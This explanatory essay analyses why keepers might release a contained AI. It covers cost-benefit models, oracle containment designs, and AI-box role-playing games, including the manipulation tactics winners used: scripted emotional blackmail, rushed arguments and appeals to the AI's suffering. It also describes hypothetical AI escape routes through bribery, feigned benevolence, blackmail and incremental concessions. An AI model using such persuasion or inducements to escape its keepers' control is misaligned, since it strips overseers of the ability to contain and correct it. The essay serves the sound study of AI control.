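# Pressure to release contained AI created by the value it offers

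## Containment, gatekeepers and the price of refusing

Containment means keeping an AI system from acting freely or from coming into wide use. A developer may run the system on an isolated computer with one narrow channel for questions and answers, or let only selected customers use it, for fear that the system or its users would cause harm. The gatekeeper is the person, company or state that decides whether containment continues. The term is familiar from a two-hour role-playing game by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which one player acts as an imprisoned AI and the other, the Gatekeeper, tries not to let it out. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the rules require the release to be knowing and voluntary, so a Gatekeeper who falls for a trick has not lost.

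Containment can fail without an escape if an AI's owners release it on purpose. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists reasons why they might do so, including profit, competition, military need and the hope of saving their own lives. Containment limits the good an AI can do as well as the harm, so whoever keeps it contained gives up some of its benefits.

In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) ask whether humanity could safely examine a message from another civilisation if it turned out to be an AI program. Their imagined researchers run the program on a computer in a box on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs standing by, and talk to it by text, since there would be no point in running it without conversation. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing capacity. Taking the offer "appears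 rational", they write, but it opens a trade with no clear limit. Later, the AI talks to a night-shift guard whose daughter is dying of cancer, and offers him the cure in return for something small.

Hippke and Learned use the scene to argue that no prison is perfect, and they also mention human error and emotion. But the guard need not be making an error. If the cure works and he has good grounds to think so, he has a reason to open the box, even though it is as strong as before.

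"Release" can mean giving the system more freedom to act, such as extra computing capacity, an internet connection, or permission to carry out a plan without a human approving each step. It can also mean giving more users access without changing what the system itself may do. The guard's decision is about freedom to act, as are most thought experiments about boxed AI. One of these concerns an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts only by answering questions, and which might therefore have almost anything to offer its keepers. Most real decisions are about users, since a company that withholds a model is usually deciding who may have it.

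Access for users comes in degrees. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Irene Solaiman's gradient of release, which runs from fully closed systems through staged release and hosted access to downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and full openness. The developer gives up some control at each step. A developer that keeps the model behind its own interface can still monitor use and withdraw permission. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that an available system is not always accessible, because many of the people affected may be unable to use it even if the developer publishes everything. A release brings benefits only when people use the system, so an announcement can overstate them. The two senses of release also overlap in practice, because a customer with access can connect a model to other software and leave it to work with little supervision.

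### Offers, lies, arguments and threats

An inducement is pressure on the gatekeeper that comes from a benefit release would bring, or that the gatekeeper believes it would bring, and that requires no false statement. A gatekeeper who hears of a real cure is under an inducement. Deception gets a decision by making the gatekeeper believe something false, such as that the AI has a cure when there is none. In persuasion by argument, the AI points out a mistake in the safety analysis, and the gatekeeper checks the work and concludes that the box was never necessary. In a threat, the AI says it will cut off the station's air unless the gatekeeper opens the box.

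These distinctions broadly follow ones that researchers already draw. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines deception as deliberately causing false beliefs and classes it as a special case of manipulation, which circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It defines rational persuasion as supplying facts and reasons, and says this succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. The scheme has no separate category for offers, although an offer changes the consequences of release, while an argument changes what the gatekeeper believes about them.

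Persuasion and inducement often occur together, since someone has to tell the gatekeeper what the AI offers. But an inducement can exist without anyone arguing for release. A hospital director who knows that a withheld model would catch tumours her doctors miss is under pressure even when the model is switched off. Making the AI perfectly honest, or detecting every lie, would not remove that pressure.

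Philosophers have long disputed whether an honest offer can be coercive. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* gives the usual distinction: a threat proposes to make someone worse off for refusing, and an offer proposes to make them better off for agreeing. Which one a proposal is depends on the baseline used for comparison. Robert Nozick's example was a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. A contained AI could produce the same ambiguity. Suppose it has given a hospital a new drug design every month, and will supply the next one only if its keepers connect it to the internet. This is a threat compared with the usual monthly delivery, but an offer compared with a world without the system.

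Joel Feinberg went further and held that some offers do coerce, because the person's only alternative is unacceptable. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. The guard on the moon is in a similar position. *Payment in challenge studies* applies a narrower test, from Alan Wertheimer, to payments for volunteers in infection research. Under this test, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise be and gives them no reasonable alternative to complying. A payment is not coercive by this standard, because it adds an option and the person can still decline. The guard is therefore free on Wertheimer's view, but may not be on Feinberg's. The answer affects how much to blame him if he accepts, but he loses his daughter by refusing in either case.

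### What release would add

The opportunity cost of refusal is the value lost by keeping the system contained instead of releasing it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes the extreme case, in which the keepers seal a superintelligent AI inside a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals, and forgo its "enormous potential benefits" altogether. Few gatekeepers would go so far. Researchers who can put questions to a boxed AI may get a cancer cure from it without releasing it. A company can also use its model in-house without selling access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes "privileged access", under which staff, possibly the whole company, work with a system before any outside customer does.

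A gatekeeper should weigh the marginal value of release, which is the value it would add beyond what the system already provides while contained. If a system would provide 60 units of value once released and provides 50 while contained, a gatekeeper who refuses gives up 10. People who hear about everything AI could do for medicine may count the whole 60 as the loss.

Marginal value also differs between recipients. The developer's own engineers gain little from a public launch of a model they already use, but a small security team that has been denied access may gain a great deal, and so may a criminal. A single figure for the benefit of release would hide these differences, and most of the decision depends on them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of decisions about downloadable weights, recommends that a release memorandum list each class of actor affected and estimate its chance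 of access under restriction and under release.

### The lone gatekeeper's test

The choice can be set out as a small sum. It is an illustration, and no developer is known to decide this way. Let *p* be the chance that release ends in disaster, *V* the marginal value of release if all goes well, and *L* the loss if it does not, with *V* and *L* both measured against continued containment. Refusal then scores zero. Release brings *V* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so it looks better than refusal when

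(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*

If the chance of disaster is 5%, the marginal value is 10 and the loss is 1,000, the left side is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and the right side is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the gatekeeper should refuse. The answer would reverse if *V* rose above about 52.6 or *p* fell below about 1%. It would also reverse if the gatekeeper mistakenly used the total value of 60, because 0.95 × 60 = 57 is more than 50. The gatekeeper would then open the box for benefits that people mostly have already.

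Refusing is uncomfortable even when it is the correct decision. With these numbers, release would have gone well nineteen times out of twenty, and in each of those cases the gatekeeper gave up a benefit of 10 to prevent a disaster that was not coming. Even when refusal does prevent a disaster, nobody can point to it, whereas the patients who went without help are easy to find.

The calculation treats the choice as final, but a gatekeeper who can wait and learn more about *p* may lose only the value of the delay. It also assumes that the gatekeeper has no rivals. If somebody else may release a comparable system, refusing no longer reduces the danger to zero. Finally, the calculation covers a single decision, while Hippke and Learned describe a trade made in instalments. If each small concession carries a 1% chance of disaster, twenty of them carry about an 18% chance.

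A harder objection is that some losses do not belong in such a sum. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) considers technologies that would greatly improve the human condition if they worked but might end civilisation if they failed, and asks whether any such risk is small enough to justify taking. If *L* is infinite, the inequality rules out every release with *p* above zero. It would also have ruled out the first nuclear test in 1945, because some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They judged the chance exceptionally small and went ahead. Hippke and Learned reason similarly about alien messages. They argue that nobody can make such a message safe, but strongly encourage people to read it because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large.

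Baum starts with Russian roulette for a million dollars. With one bullet in six chambers, *p* is 1/6, and the inequality favours playing when the prize is worth more than a fifth of what the player stands to lose. Most people refuse, but Baum observes that the game starts to look more attractive to someone who is broke and chronically ill, and so has less to lose and more to gain. Sotala reports the same idea from the economist James Miller: someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might rationally free a dangerous AI for a small chance of rescue if they mainly care about their own survival. In these cases the gatekeeper's prospects without the AI have worsened, while the AI may be no less dangerous than before.

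The inequality treats *p* and *V* as separate inputs, but research ethicists have long worried that a large enough payment leads people to underrate the risk, in which case the two are not separate. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, tested this without deceiving participants. The first experiment offered American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, and let them first choose a video arguing for or against. The higher payment raised the share choosing the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%. In a second experiment, participants could earn €20 to €80 by risking a loss of €100. As the payment rose, they leaned further towards an adviser known to favour taking the risk.

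Yet a rational person would also seek more encouraging advice as the payment rises, because they would lose more by wrongly refusing and less by wrongly accepting. Ambuehl found many bad decisions but no evidence that higher payments made people worse off. This is only partly reassuring for gatekeepers. A company with a great deal to gain from release may well look for encouraging safety evidence without anyone acting in bad faith, and while Ambuehl's participants ate the insects themselves, a mistaken release could harm people outside the company.

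### Who gains and who pays

A gatekeeper may receive most of *V* and bear very little of *L*. In the example above, with a 5% risk and a loss of 1,000, suppose the company that owns the system receives the whole benefit of 10 but bears only a tenth of the loss. Its expected benefit is 9.5 and its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it releases the system. For everyone together, the expected benefit is still 9.5, but the expected loss is 50. In Baum's dilemma the mismatch is as large as it can be, because all of civilisation, including future generations, could bear the loss.

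Ordinary businesses face a milder form of this pressure. Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as evidence that firms will trust automated systems with large sums when the likely profit is big enough. He expects start-ups to take greater risks than established companies, which have more to lose from a malfunction.

The mismatch can also make officials too cautious. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for the patients cured has reason to refuse release even when the inequality favours it. Pressure from people who want the benefit may then correct a mistaken refusal.

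Health, profit and strategic advantage are the kinds of value that recur in the thought experiments and in actual decisions about AI models. Health benefits go mostly to people other than the gatekeeper, so the pressure they create is usually moral, though for the guard it is also personal. Profit goes to the owner, who is often the gatekeeper too. Strategic advantage goes to a state or company that wants to stay ahead, and Sotala's examples are military. Some missile-defence systems already give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, because a slower defence would be useless. A strategic advantage also loses its value once a rival catches up, whereas a cure is worth as much to a patient even if a second laboratory has found it too.

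## A question-answering AI that can offer its keepers anything

An oracle AI only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous, and part of the danger comes from its keepers. In the paper's discussion of human weaknesses, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a superintelligent oracle could "literally offer us the world". A human prisoner can bribe a guard only with what friends outside can pay, but an oracle that can design drugs, pick investments or plan a war has something to offer nearly anyone who might be able to release it.

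Choosing unselfish keepers would not solve the problem. An official who would turn down money may still want to end malaria, and the more she cares about other people, the more she will value an AI's offer to do it. Competition also makes keepers hasty, because a team that expects another laboratory to finish first has less time to check each answer and less patience with the rules that require checking.

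No experiment supports this argument, and it assumes an oracle that can deliver almost anything. Keepers would find a weaker system easier to refuse. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list bribery and feigned benevolence as separate ways an oracle might get out, along with blackmail and answers that subtly change the world until somebody releases it.

### From a small trade to public pressure

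Hippke and Learned's alien AI asks for only 10% more computing capacity in exchange for a cancer cure, and it would stay in its box on the moon. But if the keepers accepted the same terms each time, eight trades would more than double its capacity. What the AI offers can also be dangerous. Hippke and Learned ask what the keepers should do if the cure turns out to be blueprints for nanobots, microscopic machines that nobody on the project understands. The keepers could build the nanobots and release them into the world while the AI remained in its box.

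The public could press for the AI's release, as well as the guard with the dying daughter. Hippke and Learned expect news of the project to leak, after which a movement on Earth might demand the AI's release on religious or philosophical grounds. If the AI promised a cure or salvation, a cult could form, and perhaps a majority of the population would want the AI released. They doubt that a democratic government should, or even could, resist a majority of its people. They add that dictatorships are unstable and eventually fall, so they conclude that the AI would get out in the end.

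That conclusion is premature, because a government can resist a majority for years, and the people who overthrow a dictator may also want to keep the AI contained. Hippke and Learned also argue more formally that if the AI has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get free. This is true if the chance stays the same. At 1% a year, the cumulative chance of escape reaches 50% after about 69 years. But if the keepers start at 1% and halve the chance every year, the total over all future years is only about 2%. The argument therefore depends on the pressure lasting. It might last as long as people are dying of cancer, and it would weaken if doctors found a cure without the AI.

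### Owners who open the box unprompted

Sotala makes the more basic point that containment depends on people wanting to contain the AI. A careful group may confine its own AI perfectly and still achieve little, because another group can build one and release it on purpose, even if no AI has offered them anything.

His 2016 list gives four kinds of reason. The first is economic or competitive. A company could put an AI in charge because it thinks faster than managers do and has no office politics, and its competitors might then have to do the same. The American military similarly plans to move operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. The second is ethical. Some people may think it wrong to confine an advanced mind, or a designer may come to see the AI as something like a child, even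 while knowing that it cannot suffer. The third is confidence that the system is safe, and the fourth is desperation. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a 2018 summary of a longer paper, adds criminal and terrorist motives and divides confidence into the belief that the AI is too weak to do harm and the belief that it has good values.

These reasons affect the gatekeeper's decision in different ways. Profit adds to the gain from releasing the AI, and competition adds to what the gatekeeper loses by refusing. Confidence lowers the gatekeeper's estimate of the danger, and the lower estimate may be correct. The ethical reason counts the AI's own freedom as a benefit. A terrorist may want the outcome that other people count as the loss. Only confident gatekeepers release the AI because they think it is safe, so the others may release it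 knowing the danger.

Desperate gatekeepers are the hardest to dissuade with better safety evidence. The economist James Miller describes a gatekeeper who is dying or losing a war and may free the AI despite knowing the danger. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling human-level AI, calls that choice rational for someone who mainly wants to survive.

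Suppose a man with a 1% chance of surviving his illness controls a boxed AI. If he releases it, there is a 10% chance that it cures him and a 90% chance that it kills everyone. He releases it because he considers only his own chance of survival, not the deaths of eight billion other people. Telling him more about the danger would change his mind only if it lowered his estimate of his own chance of being cured to below 1%.

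Most dying people have someone they would not sacrifice like this, so the example depends heavily on the man's selfishness. The milder form may be more common. Miller (2023) suggests in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* that older political leaders could push for rapid development because superintelligence might extend their lives, despite a substantial risk of human extinction. They would be making the same comparison as the dying man, but over decades instead of months. Miller gives no evidence that any leader reasons this way.

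Miller's own situation later came to resemble his example. In *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he describes having a stroke at 57, caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels so deep in his brain that surgery would be extremely risky. He believes building an AI much smarter than people, without first learning to give it human values, would probably lead to extinction. He also believes AI may be his only path back to health, yet he still opposes its progress. His case does not refute the argument, because he puts his risk of another stroke at a few per cent a year, which is far from near-certain death.

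The hope of benefiting from AI has nonetheless affected his own choices. His doctors disagree about radiation treatment, which might lower his risk over several years or might fail. He leans towards leaving the condition alone, partly because AI could soon lead to much safer treatments, and partly because a risky treatment isn't worth having if AI kills everyone. A patient who waits for this reason has more to lose if developers hold the technology back.

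### When the promise is true, unenforceable or false

In the cases so far, the rescue was real or the gatekeeper had some reason to think it was. But if an AI asks for freedom now and offers a cure afterwards, its keepers must rely on a promise. If the pressure on gatekeepers does not depend on deception, it should persist even when the promise is worth less than it seems.

If an AI promises its keepers a cure and keeps that promise, the pressure to release it comes from the cure itself, and exposing lies would not reduce that pressure. Release may still be a mistake, since an AI can deliver what it promised and then do something terrible that it never mentioned. The AI is being deceptive if it uses the cure to make its keepers believe, wrongly, that it is harmless in every other respect. If the keepers reach that conclusion on their own, they are mistaken but have not been deceived.

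Suppose that the AI sincerely means to deliver the cure, but nobody can make it keep its promise once it is free. Its goals might change, or it might find a more urgent use for its time. The gatekeeper should then discount the benefit, but even the discounted benefit can easily be enough to justify release. With the earlier figures of a marginal value of 10 and a loss of 1,000, and a 0.5% chance of disaster, the expected benefit of release is 0.995 × 10 = 9.95 if the cure is certain, against an expected loss of 5. If the AI has only a 60% chance of delivering when no disaster occurs, the benefit falls to 5.97, and release still looks better. If that chance is below about one half, the gatekeeper should refuse.

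The keepers could try to avoid the problem by demanding the cure first. The AI would then have to rely on them, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* raises the possibility that a superintelligence controlled through rewards might not trust people to deliver them. The two sides could instead trade in small steps, exchanging part of the cure for part of the AI's freedom, so that neither risks much at any one step. But this is also the open-ended trade that Hippke and Learned warn about, and each exchange that both sides honor makes the next one easier to accept.

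A record of honest exchanges is poor evidence of how an AI will behave after release. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* illustrates this with King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how warmly his daughters profess their love. Two of them turn on him once they have power over him, and he had no safe way to test beforehand how they would behave then. Miller also imagines two AIs competing for people's trust. One values human welfare and paperclips equally and never lies, while the other wants to exterminate humanity and says whatever will earn trust. The honest AI admits its interest in paperclips, so its rival can use the admission against it and win. Deception therefore remains a problem even when one of the AIs is sincere, because the gatekeeper cannot tell which one it is.

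The last possibility is that the AI is lying and has no cure. If the gatekeeper opens the box because he believes the claim, he has been deceived, and exposing the lie would remove the pressure it created. The case is less simple if he doubts the claim. Suppose the dying man thinks there is a 3% chance that the AI has a cure, and would have put the chance at 2%, based on its ability, if it had said nothing. Both figures are higher than his 1% chance of surviving otherwise, so if he cares only about survival, he would release the AI with or without the lie.

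A gatekeeper who recognizes that the AI's promise is false may still face pressure from people who believe it. The movement that Hippke and Learned imagine could believe in a false cure and vote out a government that refused to free the AI. Some benefits also don't depend on a promise from the AI. A company that can charge for access earns money from customers who use the system, whatever the AI has said about its intentions.

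Pressure to release the AI can therefore persist even if its promise is worthless, but not if everyone with a say in the decision knows this and expects nothing else from release. Otherwise, the strength of the pressure depends on what the gatekeeper, or anyone who can overrule the gatekeeper, expects to gain.

### What the keepers can get without opening the box

A serious objection to this whole line of argument is that an oracle has less left to bargain with if it gives away its cures through a text channel. If researchers can ask for a drug design, then test and manufacture the drug themselves, release adds little, and the dying man can have his cure while the AI stays contained. The premise is plausible, since AI companies got valuable results from unreleased models in 2026.

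Armstrong and O'Rourke strengthen the objection with two designs for an oracle that gives useful answers and will not manipulate its keepers into releasing it. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead to its release.

Their counterfactual oracle answers each question as if nobody would ever read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system does hide the answer from everyone, in what they call an erasure. It then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

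*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. Any answer that could persuade a reader earns nothing, so the oracle does best by predicting accurately for the cases without readers.

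The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that its keepers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". It would still prefer an answer that led to its release, but no such answer is on the list. It must also care only about the reward for its present answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together.

Both designs limit what the keepers can learn. A counterfactual oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. It also predicts what will happen if its forecast stays secret. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose results improved when investors saw a good forecast. A company that would have made 6 without publicity made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for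 hidden forecasts, but not for published ones. If keepers trust no message longer than five bits, a low-bandwidth oracle can choose among only 32 answers. Two such oracles could together choose among 1,024, but two messages that are safe separately might be dangerous together.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe an earlier proposal by Yampolskiy to restrict keepers to questions that people could eventually answer without a superintelligence. A researcher with two possible cancer treatments could ask which to pursue first. The answer might save years, but the oracle would never supply a treatment that people could not have found themselves, which is what many keepers would most want from it. More generally, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) says that the most reliable containment measures greatly reduce computing performance and what the system can do. Tighter containment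 therefore tends to increase how much more keepers would gain by releasing the AI, which weakens the objection.

Useful answers also change how keepers see the oracle. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a concern about APACHE, an expert system that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may follow its recommendations routinely and find them difficult to challenge, until the program in effect dictates clinical decisions. Officials may also follow the machine to avoid being accused of poor judgement.

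Trust of this kind can outweigh the fall in marginal value. The gatekeeper refused release when the chance of disaster was 5%, the marginal value was 10 and the loss was 1,000. Suppose years of good answers halve the marginal value to 5, because people now get so much from the box, but also persuade the gatekeeper that the chance of disaster is only 0.4%. The expected gain from release is now 0.996 × 5 = 4.98 and the expected loss is 0.004 × 1,000 = 4, so the gatekeeper opens the box. The lower estimate may be right, but Lear's difficulty applies to it, because good drug designs are strong evidence that the oracle knows chemistry but much weaker evidence of what it would do if free.

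As keepers come to trust the AI, they may ask it for more, such as a second cure after the first, and the people who check each answer become the bottleneck. In some fields the delay destroys most of the value. High-frequency trading programs decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly. They think owners could fairly easily turn an oracle into a system that acts freely, and that many would have an incentive to. They therefore regard oracles as a useful stepping stone but not a solution in themselves.

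None of these works measures whether useful answers satisfy keepers more than they tempt them to release the AI, and this probably depends on the benefit offered. The objection is strongest for something like a drug design, which fits into a text answer and loses little value while people check it. It is weakest when the advantage comes from acting faster than an opponent.

Keepers may also give up control without ever deciding to release the AI. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it, and the corporation does what the AI recommends even though it is still in its box. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs might stop an oracle from reaching this position through manipulation, but employees would still have the same reasons to defer to it.

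When Miller co-wrote a paper on the oracle approach in 2020, he thought it plausible that humanity would be extremely cautious about deploying powerful AI. By 2023, in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, he expected superintelligent systems to go online shortly after they became commercially viable.

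## Role-playing games in which a boxed AI asks to be let out

In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe inside a sealed computer because its keepers could always refuse to let it out. He proposed a role-playing game as a test. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, and they would type in a private chat channel for at least two hours. In the game, releasing the AI meant giving it freedom to act. The gatekeeper could decide in advance to believe anything and would receive $10 for keeping the AI in its box.

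In the game, a person plays an oracle that can offer its keepers anything. Whether the game shows that people will open the box for a large enough benefit depends on the rules about offers as much as on who won.

### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky won two games in 2002 and wrote the detailed rules after the second. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) he describes three more, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

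The best-documented later player, who uses the name Tuxedage, reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) that he beat SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who had won all his previous games. Tuxedage then lost twice to people who had paid $300 each to play. He finished with three wins and three losses, but one of the wins appears to have been as gatekeeper, which would leave two wins in five games as the AI.

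| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Cost to the gatekeeper of releasing the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three others | Thousands of dollars | One release, then two refusals |
| By January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not known | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released |
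| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Up to $750 | Refused |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Up to $750 | Refused |
| Later in 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not known | Released |

The AI won five of these ten games. It won all three in which the gatekeeper had $40 or less to lose, and only one of the five with higher stakes. The gatekeeper who lost at higher stakes later explained that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, and he still favoured boxing AI after letting one out.

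Ten games are too few to show whether a few hundred real dollars outweigh any imaginary benefit or whether people who bet thousands of dollars that they won't give in are more stubborn to begin with.

### A cure that costs nothing to refuse

The rules forbid the AI player from offering the other player, the gatekeeper, anything real, such as $100 after the game. Within the story, the AI may offer "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain". If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both players must treat it as genuine. The AI player also decides the result of any test, so the gatekeeper cannot announce that the cure killed the patients. But the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character, and may still refuse to release the AI after accepting the cure.

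The cure is a poor bribe because once the AI has handed it over, it no longer gives the gatekeeper a reason to release the AI. The AI could withhold the cure until it was free, but then the gatekeeper would have to rely on a promise. One reader of Tuxedage's account called this an impasse, because the gatekeeper has no incentive to keep his word once he has the cure, and the AI has no incentive to spare the Earth once it is out.

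In *AI box*, a discussion of what an AI might say in one sentence to save itself, contributors considered how humans could trust a deal with it. One suggested that the AI give a short proof that it could credibly commit to deals with humans. Another replied that he would rather leave a friendly AI free to do whatever was best, and could not trust an unfriendly one to interpret the deal as he did. A third thought the AI would have to lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. For instance, it could give people a reliable kill switch in return for an agreed share of the galaxy's stars.

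Delay also has no consequences in the game. A gatekeeper who wants a week to think can have it, because the AI player can declare that a week has passed. If a real keeper took a week to decide whether to accept a real cure, treatment would be delayed by a week and some patients would die. The rules also let a gatekeeper accept dangerous gifts without losing, such as blueprints for a nanotechnology device that a real AI could obviously use to escape, because only a voluntary release counts as a loss. The game therefore doesn't cover Hippke and Learned's worry about a cure that turns out to be nanobots.

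More important, the patients in the game aren't real. A real keeper who refuses may leave people to die, whereas a player who refuses collects $10. If the player cares only about real consequences, he should refuse however much the AI offers. The offer can sway him only if he sincerely asks what his character ought to do. A contributor to *AI box role plays* argues similarly that a real gatekeeper might open the box because the consequences would be better, while a role-player ignores the consequences in the story to win.

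People who have played the AI seem to agree that simple offers fail. Some readers guessed that Yudkowsky had won by offering the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, and he answered that the gatekeeper would probably keep saying no. The AI player in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* decided that "phony promises and threats have no power" and tried disgust instead, threatening to send the gatekeeper hours of revolting text that he had not prepared. The gatekeeper typed "Acknowledged", and the AI player eventually gave up.

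One gatekeeper did take the benefits of release seriously. Before his game with Tuxedage, Alexei worried that he might feel compelled to open the box if the AI player invented a backstory in which the builders had been extremely careful about safety. He asked for and got the power to decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day he refused, he could reply that in this world nobody dies. In the terms of the earlier inequality, he could make *p* as high as he liked and set *V* to zero. He won, but afterwards believed he would have lost under the original rules. His opinion is weaker evidence than the result of a game, but it suggests that an argument about the harm done by refusing can trouble a player who enters into the story.

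### What the winners did instead

Tuxedage prepared for SoundLogic by researching his personality and his views on ethics and AI. He scripted 30 to 40 tactics, including logical arguments, pleading and emotional blackmail, and chose the seven or eight he expected to have time for. He also made his arguments quickly so that SoundLogic could not consider them carefully. This is manipulation in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, because it worked by weakening the gatekeeper's ability to reason. SoundLogic later said that, after some thought, he no longer stood by his decision. Someone who had accepted a good offer on its merits would be less likely to change his mind afterwards.

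The players of a 2015 game published most of its log. The AI mainly argued that keeping it confined was cruel, saying it might be reliving the same imprisonment over and over, with its memory erased each time. The gatekeeper, who had put his chance of losing at 0%, released it after two hours and 32 minutes. The benefit at stake was the AI's own freedom from suffering, which is closer to Sotala's ethical reason for release than to a bribe.

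In *Reflections on being an AI in a box*, Garret (2008) describes his attempt at playing the AI as improvised drama. He gave his AI a name, a personality and a long history, hoping to draw the gatekeeper into the story, but he lost. He was still convinced that a superhuman AI would have no trouble getting out.

Yudkowsky has said only that he used no clever trick and won "the hard way". After talking to him, Garret came to believe that Yudkowsky had simply argued that releasing the AI would be good, without believing it himself. If so, he won partly by appealing to the benefits of release, although those benefits were imaginary and the gatekeepers knew he was trying to win. Nobody can check Garret's account while the transcripts remain secret.

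### What one success proves

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He chose his early opponents from people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing, and Tuxedage chose some of his opponents by how much they would pay. Some gatekeepers who won may not have reported their games because they saw nothing worth writing about. A commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* said this was why he had not reported his own win.

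Secrecy also makes the results harder to trust, since a gatekeeper might have agreed to say he lost to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Tuxedage let a previous opponent read the log of the SoundLogic game, and the opponent confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This makes simple fraud less likely, but outsiders still don't know which argument worked.

Yudkowsky kept his winning arguments secret because he thought readers shown one would say it would never have worked on them, and would stay just as confident that they could refuse. This reasoning has some force, because an AI player can tailor the argument to the person. But keeping the arguments secret means asking sceptics to accept the result without evidence that would help them judge it.

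*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into releasing him within a few hours, and suggests that the game's results may come from the kind of people who play it. Guards have real reasons to refuse, such as keeping their jobs. But most prisoners have little to offer, so the comparison is better evidence about persuasion than about inducement. The gatekeeper who lost the third of Yudkowsky's games said that a real boxed AI would create real reasons both to refuse and to open the box.

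In the comments on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one sceptic offered to play as gatekeeper for $10,000 of his own money against $1,000 of the AI player's. Anyone with more than about a 9% chance of beating him should have accepted, but nobody in the discussion did. He would have lost $10,000 by releasing the AI, which gave him an excellent reason to ignore everything it said. The lack of takers is therefore weak evidence about how a gatekeeper who stood to gain from releasing the AI would behave.

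The defenders' best reply is that a single honest counterexample refutes the claim that no combination of words could ever make a determined person open the box. The gatekeeper in that account had thought it impossible to lose to an ordinary human, but gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours, with no money at stake. A real AI might have years instead of hours, could be far more persuasive than Ra, and might escape without anyone's consent.

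If the reports are honest, that reply shows that "nobody could persuade me" is not a reliable security plan. It doesn't show how often a real keeper would give in, or whether someone who had resisted every argument would accept a true and valuable offer.

### Experiments on persuasion by real models

Controlled studies of AI persuasion avoid several of these problems by assigning people at random and using actual models. For the main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, and human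 persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

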